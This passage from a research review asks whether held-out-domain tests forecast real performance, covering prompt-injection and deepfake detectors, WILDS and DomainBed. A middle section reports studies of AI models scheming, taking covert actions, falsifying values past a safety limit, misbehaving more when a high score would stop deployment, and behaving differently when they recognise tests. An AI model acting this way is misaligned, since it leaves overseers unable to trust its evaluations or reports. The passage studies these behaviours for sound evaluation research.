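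Every attack in the study existed before the detector did. Some of the attacks in LLMail came from a contest in which people adapted them to other defences, but not to this detector. Fomin therefore says that the method measures performance on fixed new data, not robustness to adaptive attackers, and cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who bypassed twelve recent defences with adaptive attacks and argued that fixed tests overstate robustness.

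The argument about attackers applies less to false alarms. People who send harmless emails aren't trying to trigger the detector, so it is more reasonable to treat their messages as draws from a stable population. When the Enron dataset was left out of training, the detector wrongly flagged 17.4% of its emails. A company planning to screen its own emails could treat this as a rough warning about false alarms. It would have much less reason to use the 71.4% result on LLMail to forecast how many attacks the detector would catch.

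Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also found large drops on new sources in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* They trained jailbreak detectors on four sources and tested them on five others. The detectors that needed the least computation, which rely on word and character frequencies, all had F1 scores below 0.43. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Since 97% of the test prompts were attacks, a detector that flagged everything would have scored about 0.98.

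The same lightweight detectors did well on a different test, in which the researchers randomly altered the text of prompts from familiar sources. The best of them beat a much larger neural network by more than 26 points. A detector's success with one kind of change therefore poorly predicted its success with another. The random alterations were also easier to prepare for than an attacker's would be, because nobody chose them to exploit a particular detector's mistakes.

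### Deepfakes in laboratories and in circulation

Deepfakes are images, videos or sound recordings made or altered with AI to look or sound real. Researchers often test a deepfake detector on datasets it wasn't trained on, which they call cross-dataset evaluation. They can then check the scores in a way that is rarely possible for other attacks, by collecting suspected deepfakes in circulation and trying to establish which are fake.

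*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-source detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. The material came from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection service. The paper compared the results with each detector's AUC on the test data from the detector's original publication.

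| Medium | Detector | AUC on original test data | AUC on material from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Video | Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Audio | RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Image | UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Image | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Image | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 |

The original scores in the table for FTCN and Styleflow are the most comparable to a held-out-domain score, because their developers trained them on one collection of altered videos, FaceForensics++, and the scores come from other collections. Both detectors had seemed to work well on those other collections, but on the 2024 videos they did no better than guessing, or barely better.

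One reason may be that the laboratory datasets resemble each other. *Deepfake Detection Generalization with Diffusion Noise* (2026) points out that two datasets can contain fakes made by the same generative models. A detector trained on one may then do well on the other because it has already learned to recognise those models' output. The paper recommends holding out generative models instead of datasets, which is a stricter test but still can't include models that don't exist yet.

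Part of the drop probably has causes other than the change of domain. People often sent material to TrueMedia.org because they couldn't tell whether it was real, so the collection is likely harder than a random sample of what circulates. The labels are also imperfect, though reviewers who rechecked a tenth of the data disagreed with the original real-or-fake label in at most 2.1% of cases.

Poor tuning explains some of the weak results from later training. Chandra and colleagues retrained the nine detectors on 60% of the new material and tested them on the rest. The best video detector's AUC rose to 0.82 and the best audio detector's to 0.92, while the image detectors improved less. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) then raised the accuracy of the approach behind one of the image detectors from 63% to 81% by tuning it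 better. This shows that the images were less difficult than they first seemed, but it doesn't make the original forecasts more accurate, because the developers of the open-source detectors had to make them before anyone had the 2024 material to train on.

Other researchers have found large drops on real or newer deepfakes. Lin, Lin and colleagues (*Fit for Purpose?*, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes on social media. The best AUC from any academic or government detector was about 0.75 for images and 0.74 for videos, and paid tools generally did better than free ones. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (*Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, 2025) built a detector with an AUC above 0.998 on deepfakes from the same period as its training data. The share of fakes it caught fell by over 30% on those made with techniques from six months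 later.

### A detector that keeps retraining

BitMind, a company that sells deepfake detection, tries to avoid this decay by retraining its detectors on new fakes. It runs a competition that rewards some participants for making fakes and others for detecting them. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested the April 2026 version of their company's detectors. The model for videos of people had AUCs of 0.947 and 0.9985 on two standard face-swap collections outside its training data. The general video model scored 0.822 on the *Deepfake-Eval-2024* videos. Because these are different models, the gap between the scores isn't purely an effect of the data.

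The model's AUC of 0.822 was slightly higher than the best commercial result from the earlier study, but the model would still miss many fakes in practice. When the threshold is set to flag 1% of genuine videos, it catches only 24% of fakes. On a platform with a million genuine videos and 1,000 fakes, it would flag about 10,000 genuine videos and 240 fakes.

Another BitMind result gives some support to the idea that past data can prepare a detector for future attackers. Miyachi and Uys froze the April models and tested them on fakes that competitors made more than two months later to fool detectors. The image model caught 92.3% of about 16,000 images, and the video model caught 80.0% of about 17,000 videos, with little change over three weeks. The test stream contained no genuine images or videos, so these figures don't show how often the models would raise false alarms on comparable genuine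 material. The competitors were also trying to fool the competition's detectors, which were related to the frozen models but not identical.

Most people who spread deepfakes are probably trying to fool other people, not a particular detector. The drops in detector performance on circulating deepfakes are therefore mainly evidence that attackers' tools change, and only weak evidence about what happens when someone studies one detector and attacks it. Such an attack should be harder for the detector to handle, because the attacker can learn from its mistakes.

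### Every held-out environment is still a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, creates a similar problem even without an attacker. A developer can test a model in environments that were not in its training, with new tasks, new tools and different designers, but all of them are still tests. Leaving a domain out exposed the colour cue in Colored MNIST because one domain reversed it. Signs of a test may be present in every environment the developer has, so leaving one out may not expose a model's reliance on them.

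Suppose a model deceives its users in 5% of the situations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate of deception will be 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%. If it misclassifies 5% of real situations as tests, the rate in deployment will be 0.95 × 5% = 4.75%. Adding a hundred test environments of the same kind would make the 0.5% estimate more precise but no closer to 4.75%.

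OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) shows how this can complicate a result that looks very good. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried to train models not to scheme. A model schemes when it pretends to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. Scheming is difficult to measure directly, so the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

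Researchers trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and require the model to report violations and raise conflicts with its overseers. The researchers then tested the models in more than 180 environments, grouped into 26 evaluations. Separate researchers built these environments with other methods and for other uses, to make the tests as different as possible from the training.

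| Test | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3, unseen environments | 13% | 0.4% | About 33-fold |
| Covert actions by o4-mini, unseen environments | 8.7% | 0.3% | About 29-fold |
| Deception in conversations resembling real use | 31.4% | 14.2% | About 2-fold |

The first two rows report performance on held-out domains, and by that measure the training generalised extremely well. This wasn't full leave-one-domain-out validation, though, because the researchers didn't rotate the environments between training and testing. The much smaller improvement in realistic conversations is also a reason for caution. OpenAI warns against comparing the rows directly, since the conversations test simpler forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, and the researchers scored them differently. It says it doesn't fully understand why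 the improvement was smaller.

Evaluation awareness is one possible explanation. After the training, the models more often recognised that they were in a test. The researchers edited the models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being tested and rarer when they added them. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. They conclude that awareness may account for part of the improvement and that models may scheme more in realistic situations. The experiment doesn't show how large that part is.

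### Measurements of awareness in 2026

Models can learn to think about tests without safety training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined a stage of o3's training that rewarded success at difficult tasks and came before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests that the model identified as alignment tests in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%, though it hadn't trained on such tests. On tests of ability, it never wrote that it was in an alignment test.

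Written reasoning may also become less revealing. In one scenario, a model has to record values that exceed a safety limit and could falsify them instead. Between the end of the stage that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied and o3's release, misbehaviour in this scenario fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders or overseers fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing such thoughts down.

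In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. They tried to make the tests harder to recognise by reconstructing the tools and instructions of Claude Code, a real coding product. Another model played the user and simulated the tools' output. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often raised the possibility that they were being tested. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%.

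The researchers then separated two possible signs of a test, the task and the simulated setting. When they used their system to recreate ordinary coding tasks from AISI's own work, the models had trouble distinguishing the results from records of real use. The best model was right only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models were considerably better at spotting the sabotage scenarios, because those tasks looked like tests even in a realistic setting.

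It may be impossible to keep a model from suspecting a test when the test involves dangerous situations that rarely occur in ordinary use. Souly and colleagues argue that this suspicion matters less if the model will face the same tasks after deployment, because it would then suspect a test there too and behave the same way. They also acknowledge that their tests could miss a model that commits sabotage only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it.

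In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. So models can usually tell tests from real use, and the problem seems to be growing.

The researchers asked each model directly and chose the questions that worked best for it, so these AUCs don't measure how often a model thinks about tests on its own. The researchers regard the results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, if the models answered honestly. The results also depend on the choice of transcripts. Models from every family tended to judge conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, and which model wrote a conversation accounted for about 11% of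 the variation in scores.

Models rarely recognised OpenAI's deployment simulations as tests, but for rare, high-stakes situations there may be no past conversations to replay.

### What a failed test still reveals

Defenders of held-out tests reply that failing one is informative even if passing one is not. Fomin's detector missed most of HarmBench, a public dataset whose prompts an attacker could reuse without studying the detector. An adaptive attacker should do at least as well. Similarly, if evaluation awareness only improves a model's behaviour, then the original o3's 13% rate of covert actions is a low estimate of its rate in similar situations that it took to be real.

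Test awareness also doesn't always hide bad behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that misbehaviour stayed common or increased in many of their scenarios even when the model often reasoned about how it might be graded or monitored. In one test, o3 learned that a high score would stop its deployment. Between the end of the training stage they studied and o3's release, reasoning about graders and overseers rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of cases, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Developers can find these failures with an ordinary held-out test, even when the model is aware of being tested.

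The reply holds only if models behave better when they know they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* notes that a model may instead behave badly because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. It may also misjudge what the test rewards. In either case, the test overstates how often the model would misbehave in deployment. Developers therefore have to examine what caused a failure before treating it as a forecast.

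*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that results from test-aware models can still be informative if people limit the claims they base on them. For the OpenAI and Apollo study, a limited claim would be that the trained o3 rarely took covert actions in unfamiliar tests, some of which it probably recognised as tests. A claim about how often it takes them in real use would need further evidence.

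The same difficulty arises after a developer tries to fix a failure. Suppose a developer finds covert actions in one environment, trains the model to stop, and sees none in another held-out environment. The training may have removed the tendency or taught the model to conceal it better. OpenAI points out that these outcomes look the same from the outside, so the second test can't show which one occurred, no matter how unfamiliar its environment is to the model.

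## How well WILDS and DomainBed scores have carried over

Even when there are no attackers and models can't tell they are being tested, researchers disagree about whether a better score on WILDS or DomainBed has meant better performance on other shifted data or in real use. Most of the evidence comes from experiments published between 2020 and 2023 on image models that are now old. It suggests that the benchmarks are better at predicting how models will rank than how well each will perform. Models that did well on some unfamiliar datasets tended to do well on others, but the drop in a new domain ranged from nothing to more than 20 points.

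### The drops WILDS reported

Koh and colleagues trained networks in the standard way on each WILDS dataset and compared their performance on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. The table shows four of the ten tasks. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

| Task | Measure | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming animals at new wildlife cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
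| Finding tumours in slides from a new hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Identifying land use in later satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Estimating wealth from satellite images of new countries | Correlation with surveys, urban or rural, whichever is lower | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The size of each drop depends partly on which data count as familiar. The 93.2% for tumours comes from pieces of the same 30 slides that supplied the training data, which is an easy test. For the two satellite tasks, Koh and colleagues used a stricter comparison. They added some images from the test years or countries to the training data, then tested on different images from the same years or countries. This separates the effect of unfamiliarity from any extra difficulty in the new images.

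For land use, accuracy in the worst region was about 57% on fresh images from the training years, so a developer would have seen a fall of about 25 points. The stricter comparison gives a fall of 16 points, which suggests that roughly a third of the 25-point fall came from harder images, though someone using the model experiences all of it.

Koh and colleagues wanted datasets with large performance drops, so they left out several realistic shifts that caused little or no drop, including object recognition for self-driving cars in new places and some shifts between categories of Amazon reviews.

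### Two groups of unseen cameras

The wildlife dataset allows a direct check of whether the level of performance in some new domains predicts the level in others. Koh and colleagues randomly divided 323 cameras into 243 for training, 32 for validation and 48 for the final test. Because the split was random, the validation and test cameras are interchangeable before any results are known, as the argument for held-out-domain scores requires.

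The validation and test cameras still gave quite different results. Macro F1 was 37.4 on the validation cameras and 31.0 on the test cameras, while accuracy was 62.7% and 71.6%. A forecast based on the validation cameras would have been about 6 points too high for macro F1 and 9 points too low for accuracy. Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to rare species, which may appear in only one group, and partly to the share of photos with no animal. They also stopped training when macro F1 was highest on the validation cameras, which would have raised that score somewhat.

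Errors this large occurred even with dozens of cameras in each group, so any forecast for one new camera may be unreliable. The size of the drop between familiar cameras and the test cameras also depends on the measure. Accuracy fell by only 4 points, from 75.7% to 71.6%, but macro F1 fell by 16. An ecologist who mainly wants to filter out empty photos might be satisfied with the model, but one looking for endangered species probably wouldn't be.

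### One unseen hospital as a guide to another

The tumour dataset has ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation data, and a fifth the final test data. Models trained the ordinary way averaged 84.9% accuracy at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, so the validation score was almost 15 points too high as a forecast. This error isn't representative, because Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for its slides, which were the most visually distinctive. But a developer with data from four hospitals wouldn't know whether the next hospital's slides would be as distinctive.

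Results at the fifth hospital also depended heavily on chance. Koh and colleagues trained the same network ten times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The standard deviation of the test accuracy was 6.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, two of these networks would differ by about 7 points on average. At the fourth hospital, the standard deviation was only 3.1 points, so networks with similar accuracy there could differ widely at the fifth.

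When a held-out-domain score comes from one training run per hospital, it depends on random variation between runs as well as on the method. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error to about 2 points, which is enough for comparing methods on a benchmark. But a hospital uses a single network, so its results are still subject to the full variation between runs.

Results at the fourth hospital were also a poor guide to which training method would do best at the fifth. Koh and colleagues compared ordinary training with three specialised methods: CORAL, which makes the network's internal features similar across hospitals; invariant risk minimization; and Group DRO, which concentrates on the training hospital where the model does worst.

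| Training method | Accuracy at the fourth hospital | Accuracy at the fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| Group DRO | 85.5% | 68.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 86.2% | 64.2% |
| CORAL | 86.2% | 59.5% |

The methods rank in the opposite order at the fourth and fifth hospitals. Ordinary training beat CORAL by 10.8 points at the fifth, more than three times the standard error of that difference, and nothing in the fourth hospital's results indicated this gap. The differences at the fourth hospital are small enough to be chance, so the reversal isn't evidence that good results at one hospital cause bad ones at another.

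Validating on the fourth hospital did help a little in choosing settings for ordinary training. When Koh and colleagues chose settings this way, accuracy at the fifth hospital averaged 70.3%, compared with 65.8% when they validated on the hospitals the model had trained on. On the other five datasets where they tried both methods, accuracy differed by about one point or less.

A better training set-up can remove most of the drop. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) kept the dataset's split between training and test hospitals and got 94.7% with ordinary training, 24 points more than Koh and colleagues. Ye, Li and colleagues adapted their code from DomainBed, whose standard set-up randomly recolours the training images. That may explain much of the improvement, because the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides. Koh and colleagues deliberately avoided techniques aimed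 at colour. The 70.3% therefore reflects the training method as much as the hospital, and shouldn't be read as the accuracy to expect from pathology models at new sites.

### X-rays from Spain and intensive care in the American South

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), by Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, shows how much the drop can vary between medical tasks. They adapted DomainBed's code to hospital data. They trained networks on two large American collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a Spanish one, which earlier research had found the hardest to transfer to. They also trained networks on the Spanish data to measure the effect of changing hospitals.

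| Task | Trained elsewhere | Trained on data from the test site |
|---|---|---|
| Eight chest findings, average AUC | 0.862 | 0.894 |
| Pneumonia alone, AUC | 0.718 | 0.841 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care, AUC | 0.879 | 0.852 |

The networks trained only on pneumonia (second row) lost 0.12 of AUC, about four times as much as the networks that learned all eight findings together (first row). Only the smaller loss would reassure most hospital managers. A forecast for one kind of chest X-ray model could therefore be badly wrong for another, even when the hospitals are the same.

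The third row uses records from American intensive care units. The researchers trained a model on data from the Midwest, West and Northeast and tested it on the South, which they chose because its patients seemed the most distinct. The model did at least as well as one trained on data from the South, possibly because it had more training data. The researchers conclude that the South probably wasn't a meaningfully different domain. Shandong Provincial Hospital in the ECG study also looked unusual but turned out not to be difficult.

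Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing models using a third American X-ray collection that was not in the training data. In Spain, the chosen models had an AUC of 0.845 for the eight findings and 0.697 for pneumonia, compared with 0.862 and 0.718 when models were chosen using data from the training sources. These differences are within the variation between repeats, but the unseen source didn't help, perhaps because it was American like the training data.

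### Do the same models do well on other shifts?

Rankings have carried over better. The largest test is *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022). The researchers adapted nine kinds of network, already trained on a very large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, to new tasks in more than 31,000 training runs. The 36 datasets they used included PACS, VLCS, DomainNet and Terra Incognita from DomainBed, and the tumour and land-use data from WILDS.

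Their test worked as follows:

1. Train a network on one dataset, such as the photos in PACS.
2. Measure its accuracy on new photos and on each of the other styles.
3. Pick one unfamiliar style, such as sketches, as the target.
4. Average the network's accuracy on the remaining unfamiliar styles, here art and cartoons.
5. Check how well this average ranks the networks by their accuracy on sketches, and compare it with other predictors.

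Wenzel and colleagues tested what predicts a model's accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset, using 172 pairs of training and test datasets. Where a task had enough datasets, the best predictor they found was average accuracy on the other unfamiliar datasets. Accuracy on familiar data came second among measures of general interest, and the average still improved predictions after they had taken familiar accuracy into account. Accuracy on artificially damaged images, such as those with added noise or blur, contributed little beyond familiar accuracy. They therefore recommend that anyone worried about distribution shift collect real data from other domains.

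This is the best evidence that held-out domains are useful for ranking models, but the procedure differs from leave-one-domain-out validation in two ways that probably made the rankings more reliable. The researchers trained each network on only one domain and tested that same network on every domain, so retraining added no noise. The collection also included networks trained on only ten examples of each class, and these are easy to rank below the others.

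The same study shows that error levels carry over poorly. The table gives average error rates for the best kind of network, a middling one and the worst.

| Network | Error on familiar data | Error on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 10.1% | 36.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 12.4% | 40.6% |
| DenseNet-169 | 14.5% | 44.3% |

The order is the same in both columns, but errors are more than three times as common on unfamiliar data. The relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data also varied across dataset pairs. The two rose together on some pairs and were unrelated on others. On the remaining pairs, networks with nearly equal accuracy on familiar data either differed widely on unfamiliar data or all failed on it.

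Calibration carried over worst of all the measures. A network whose stated probabilities were reliable on familiar data often gave unreliable ones on unfamiliar data. Testing calibration on other unfamiliar datasets again predicted it best, which supports medical statisticians' practice of checking calibration at each hospital they leave out.

### From ImageNet to practical datasets

Most of DomainBed's images come from datasets built for image recognition research, so progress on them might not carry over to practical problems. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested this for ImageNet in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* They retrained 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on each of six practical datasets: wildlife photos, eye scans, microscope images of proteins, skin lesions, diseased cassava leaves and satellite images.

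Among networks with at least 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a 10-point gain there went with a gain of at most half a point on eye scans, skin lesions, cassava leaves and satellite images. The gain was about 1 point on wildlife photos and 3 on proteins. The satellite task was nearly solved, so better networks had little left to gain. Eye scans still had room for improvement, because extra data and more varied training images clearly improved performance even though newer networks didn't.

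Fang and colleagues then tested whether networks' average performance on five of the practical datasets helped predict their performance on the sixth, beyond what ImageNet accuracy already predicted. It did for every dataset except the satellite images. For four of the six, the average also correlated more strongly with the networks' ranking than ImageNet accuracy did. This agrees with Wenzel and colleagues' finding that results on several relevant datasets are a better predictor than results on one popular dataset.

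However, the study doesn't test new sites. The researchers retrained every network on data from the task it would face, and their wildlife test used photos from the same locations as the training data. The results show how well a choice of network carries over to a new task, but give little evidence of how well a finished model will do at a new camera.

### Rankings of training methods

Training methods are harder to rank than networks. Ye and colleagues compared 16 of them on seven datasets and found that their ranking changed from one dataset to the next. Group DRO was third best at the new hospital in the tumour data and second worst at the new camera locations in Terra Incognita. Ordinary training was eleventh at the hospital and second best at the camera locations.

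The rank correlation between those two datasets across all 16 methods, recalculated from the published accuracies, is about 0.26. It drops to about 0.1 without MLDG, which came last on both. Some of the weakness in the correlation is due to noise, because 14 of the 16 methods scored about 94% to 96% at the hospital. But if the methods are that close, a developer gains little from knowing how they ranked on another benchmark.

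Ye and colleagues think the order changes because datasets contain two kinds of shift. Let z stand for features that don't determine the correct label, such as the background of a photo, and let p and q be the probabilities in the training and test data. The researchers define

diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features found in only one of the two

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) × Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over features found in both

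where the sum runs over the possible labels y. Both measures run from 0 to 1. Suppose that half of the digits are red and half are green in both sets, but red means "below five" 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. No colour is new, so the diversity shift is 0. The correlation shift is ½ × (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.8.

PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and the tumour slides contain mostly diversity shift, while Colored MNIST contains mostly correlation shift. Most of the methods beat ordinary training on no more than one of these two groups, so doing well on one group is a poor guide to doing well on the other.

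Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found with DomainBed that specialised methods did not consistently beat ordinary training on ordinary images, and Zhang and colleagues found the same for seven methods on chest X-rays. A developer who took DomainBed's advice and put effort into ordinary training would have lost little. Results for individual methods carried over less well. IGA was about as good as ordinary training in the comparison by Ye and colleagues, but it was one of the two worst methods on X-rays.

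### DomainBed in 2026

Newer methods have raised DomainBed scores without changing how researchers measure them. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) still leave out one domain at a time and choose models using data from the training domains. Their method, MESSI, adds six small subnetworks to an image model and learns which to use for each image. Each subnetwork is trained to detect features that some of the training domains share, rather than features common to all.

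| Network and training | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 83.8% | 66.6% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 59.8% |
| DeiT-S, ordinary training | 86.2% | 72.2% | 42.0% | 47.3% | 61.9% |
| DeiT-S, MESSI | 90.9% | 76.1% | 49.3% | 48.6% | 66.2% |

MESSI's average is 4.3 points higher than the same network's average with ordinary training. These networks are small, so the table doesn't show the highest accuracy possible in 2026. Much larger pretrained models can score higher, but their pretraining data may already include examples from the held-out domain.

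The first two rows are more useful for judging whether scores carry over. Replacing the older ResNet-50 with DeiT-S improved accuracy on PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet by 2 to 6 points. On Terra Incognita, the only one of the four with wildlife camera photos, accuracy fell by 5 points. A developer who chose between the two networks for wildlife cameras by their results on art, clip art and product pictures would have picked DeiT-S, the worse one for that use. Nguyen and colleagues also tested MESSI on the WILDS wildlife camera photos, but only to supplement their DomainBed results.

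*NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) proposes testing the same model on several held-out domains. It describes leaving out only one as a compromise that researchers make because their datasets have so few. Its own dataset has about 232,000 photos of 80 kinds of object in ten shared settings, such as on grass or in water, so researchers can hold out several settings at once. That would show how much one model's accuracy varies between new domains. Ordinary leave-one-domain-out validation can't separate this variation from the effect of retraining.

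### Forecasts from unlabelled data

A hospital or park usually has plenty of its own unlabelled images, so it could try to predict a model's accuracy from those instead of relying on a benchmark. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten ways of doing this with 1,444 trained models and 29 test datasets. One method learns a confidence threshold from labelled familiar data and takes the share of new cases above it as the predicted accuracy. Another uses how much different models agree on the new data.

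The researchers measured how well each method ranked the models by their real accuracy. A negative rank correlation means that models with higher predicted accuracy tended to have lower real accuracy.

| Test data | Confidence threshold | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificially damaged small photos (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Office-Home | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| WILDS satellite images, land use | 0.96 | 0.86 |
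| PACS | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| WILDS wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| WILDS tumour slides | 0.30 | −0.64 |

Both methods worked very well on artificial damage, which earlier papers had mostly used to test them. They were much less reliable for new cameras and hospitals. None of the ten methods reached a correlation of 0.7 on either wildlife dataset. Two other methods reached 0.75 and 0.80 on the tumour slides, but only 0.27 and 0.19 on the WILDS cameras.

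These methods don't remove the need for held-out domains, because a developer would need labelled data from similar sites to find out which method to trust. Yu and colleagues tested mainly how well the methods predict rankings, rather than levels of performance, and didn't compare them with held-out-domain scores.

### Following models into use

None of these studies followed a model from WILDS or DomainBed into everyday use. Their photos, slides and X-rays come from real cameras and hospitals, but the researchers tested models on stored data that had already been selected, cleaned and labelled. Koh and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Beede and colleagues of an eye-disease detector in clinics as an example of accuracy lost at a new site. The clinic study predates WILDS, so it can't show whether a better WILDS score would have predicted a better result.

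Wildlife cameras would be a good place to settle the matter, because conservation groups keep installing new ones and a wrong label harms no patient. A follow-up study could work like this:

1. Collect about 20 finished models with a wide range of benchmark scores, including some that differ only in their random seed.
2. Choose 40 future camera sites at random from those that conservation groups plan to open.
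3. Before any photos arrive, publish a forecast for every model from its held-out-domain score and another from its accuracy on familiar cameras.
4. Run all the models on the same incoming photos, without retraining them.
5. Have ecologists label a random sample from each site without seeing the models' answers. If accuracy is near 80%, about 700 independent photos per site would give a margin of error of 3 points.

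The researchers could then check levels and rankings separately. For levels, they would subtract each model's real accuracy from its forecast and report the average error, the spread and the worst site. For rankings, they would calculate the rank correlation at each site and the cost of choosing by the forecast:

cost = accuracy of the best model at the site − accuracy of the model with the best forecast

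The accuracy lost by not choosing the best model matters because a poor ranking can be harmless. If the best model is right 82% of the time and the chosen one 81%, the user loses only one percentage point, even if the other 18 models were ranked in the wrong order. Held-out-domain scores would be worth the extra computation for choosing models if they led to a smaller loss than accuracy on familiar domains did. Even then, they could be too inaccurate for deciding whether the chosen model is good enough for a particular site.

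Hospitals could run the same study by having models analyse new scans without showing doctors the results. It would take longer because someone has to confirm each diagnosis. The hospitals that agree to take part may also differ from those that don't.

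## Whether the held-out domain is new to a pretrained model

Researchers also disagree about what a held-out-domain score means for a pretrained model. Developers often start with a model that someone else has pretrained, largely on web data, and fine-tune it by training it further on their own data. Leave-one-domain-out validation removes a domain from the fine-tuning data but not from the pretraining data, so the model may already have been trained on data from the held-out domain.

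### Sketches left out of fine-tuning

Suppose a developer starts with CLIP, a type of model pretrained to match web images with their captions. The developer fine-tunes it on the art, cartoons and photos in PACS, then tests it on the held-out sketches. But the web has many captioned sketches, and CLIP learned from them during pretraining. If it recognises a sketch of a giraffe, it may be using what it learned then rather than generalising from the other three styles.

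*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates how common such images are in LAION, a public collection of captioned web images that researchers use to train their own versions of CLIP. After removing near-duplicates, the team had about 200 million images, and at least 7.9% of them, or 16 million, were sketches, paintings, clip art and the like, which the paper calls renditions. PACS, by comparison, has fewer than 10,000 images in total. In the older ImageNet collection, the team could confirm only 0.4% of images as renditions.

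*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) therefore proposes defining out-of-distribution separately for each training stage, as an input that is unlikely under that stage's data. Under this definition, a PACS sketch is out-of-distribution for fine-tuning but in-distribution for CLIP's pretraining.

The pretraining data may contain copies of the test images, or other images from the same domain. Removing the copies is easier than removing the other images, but the domain isn't new to the model if those other images remain.

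### How much of the score comes from ImageNet

DomainBed's standard network, ResNet-50, is also pretrained, on ImageNet. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much this pretraining contributes to the network's scores. They first trained the whole network on the familiar domains. In a separate run, they trained only the last layer on those domains, so the network had to rely on features learned from ImageNet.

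| Held-out domain | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, real photographs | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| Office-Home, clip art | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| PACS, photos | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, art | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |

The network did better on real photographs when it learned less from the training domains. But training the whole network added 31 points on sketches, which were the least similar to ImageNet of the PACS styles compared. So the sketch score in the original DomainBed experiments depended heavily on what the network learned from art, cartoons and photos, while the scores on photographs mostly reflected pretraining.

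Yu and colleagues call this leakage of information about the test data. The comparison is good evidence that the network relies on pretraining, but it doesn't show that ImageNet contains the test images. Fine-tuning can damage useful features, which would give the last-layer method an advantage even if ImageNet contained none of the test images.

They recommend two changes to DomainBed's rules. The first is to train from scratch or use self-supervised pretraining, which learns from images without labels. The second, which *NICO++* also proposes, is to test each trained model on several held-out domains, so that it is harder to tune a method to one of them. On three settings from NICO++, choosing models by their test accuracy raised that accuracy by 1.26 points with one test domain and by 0.72 points with three.

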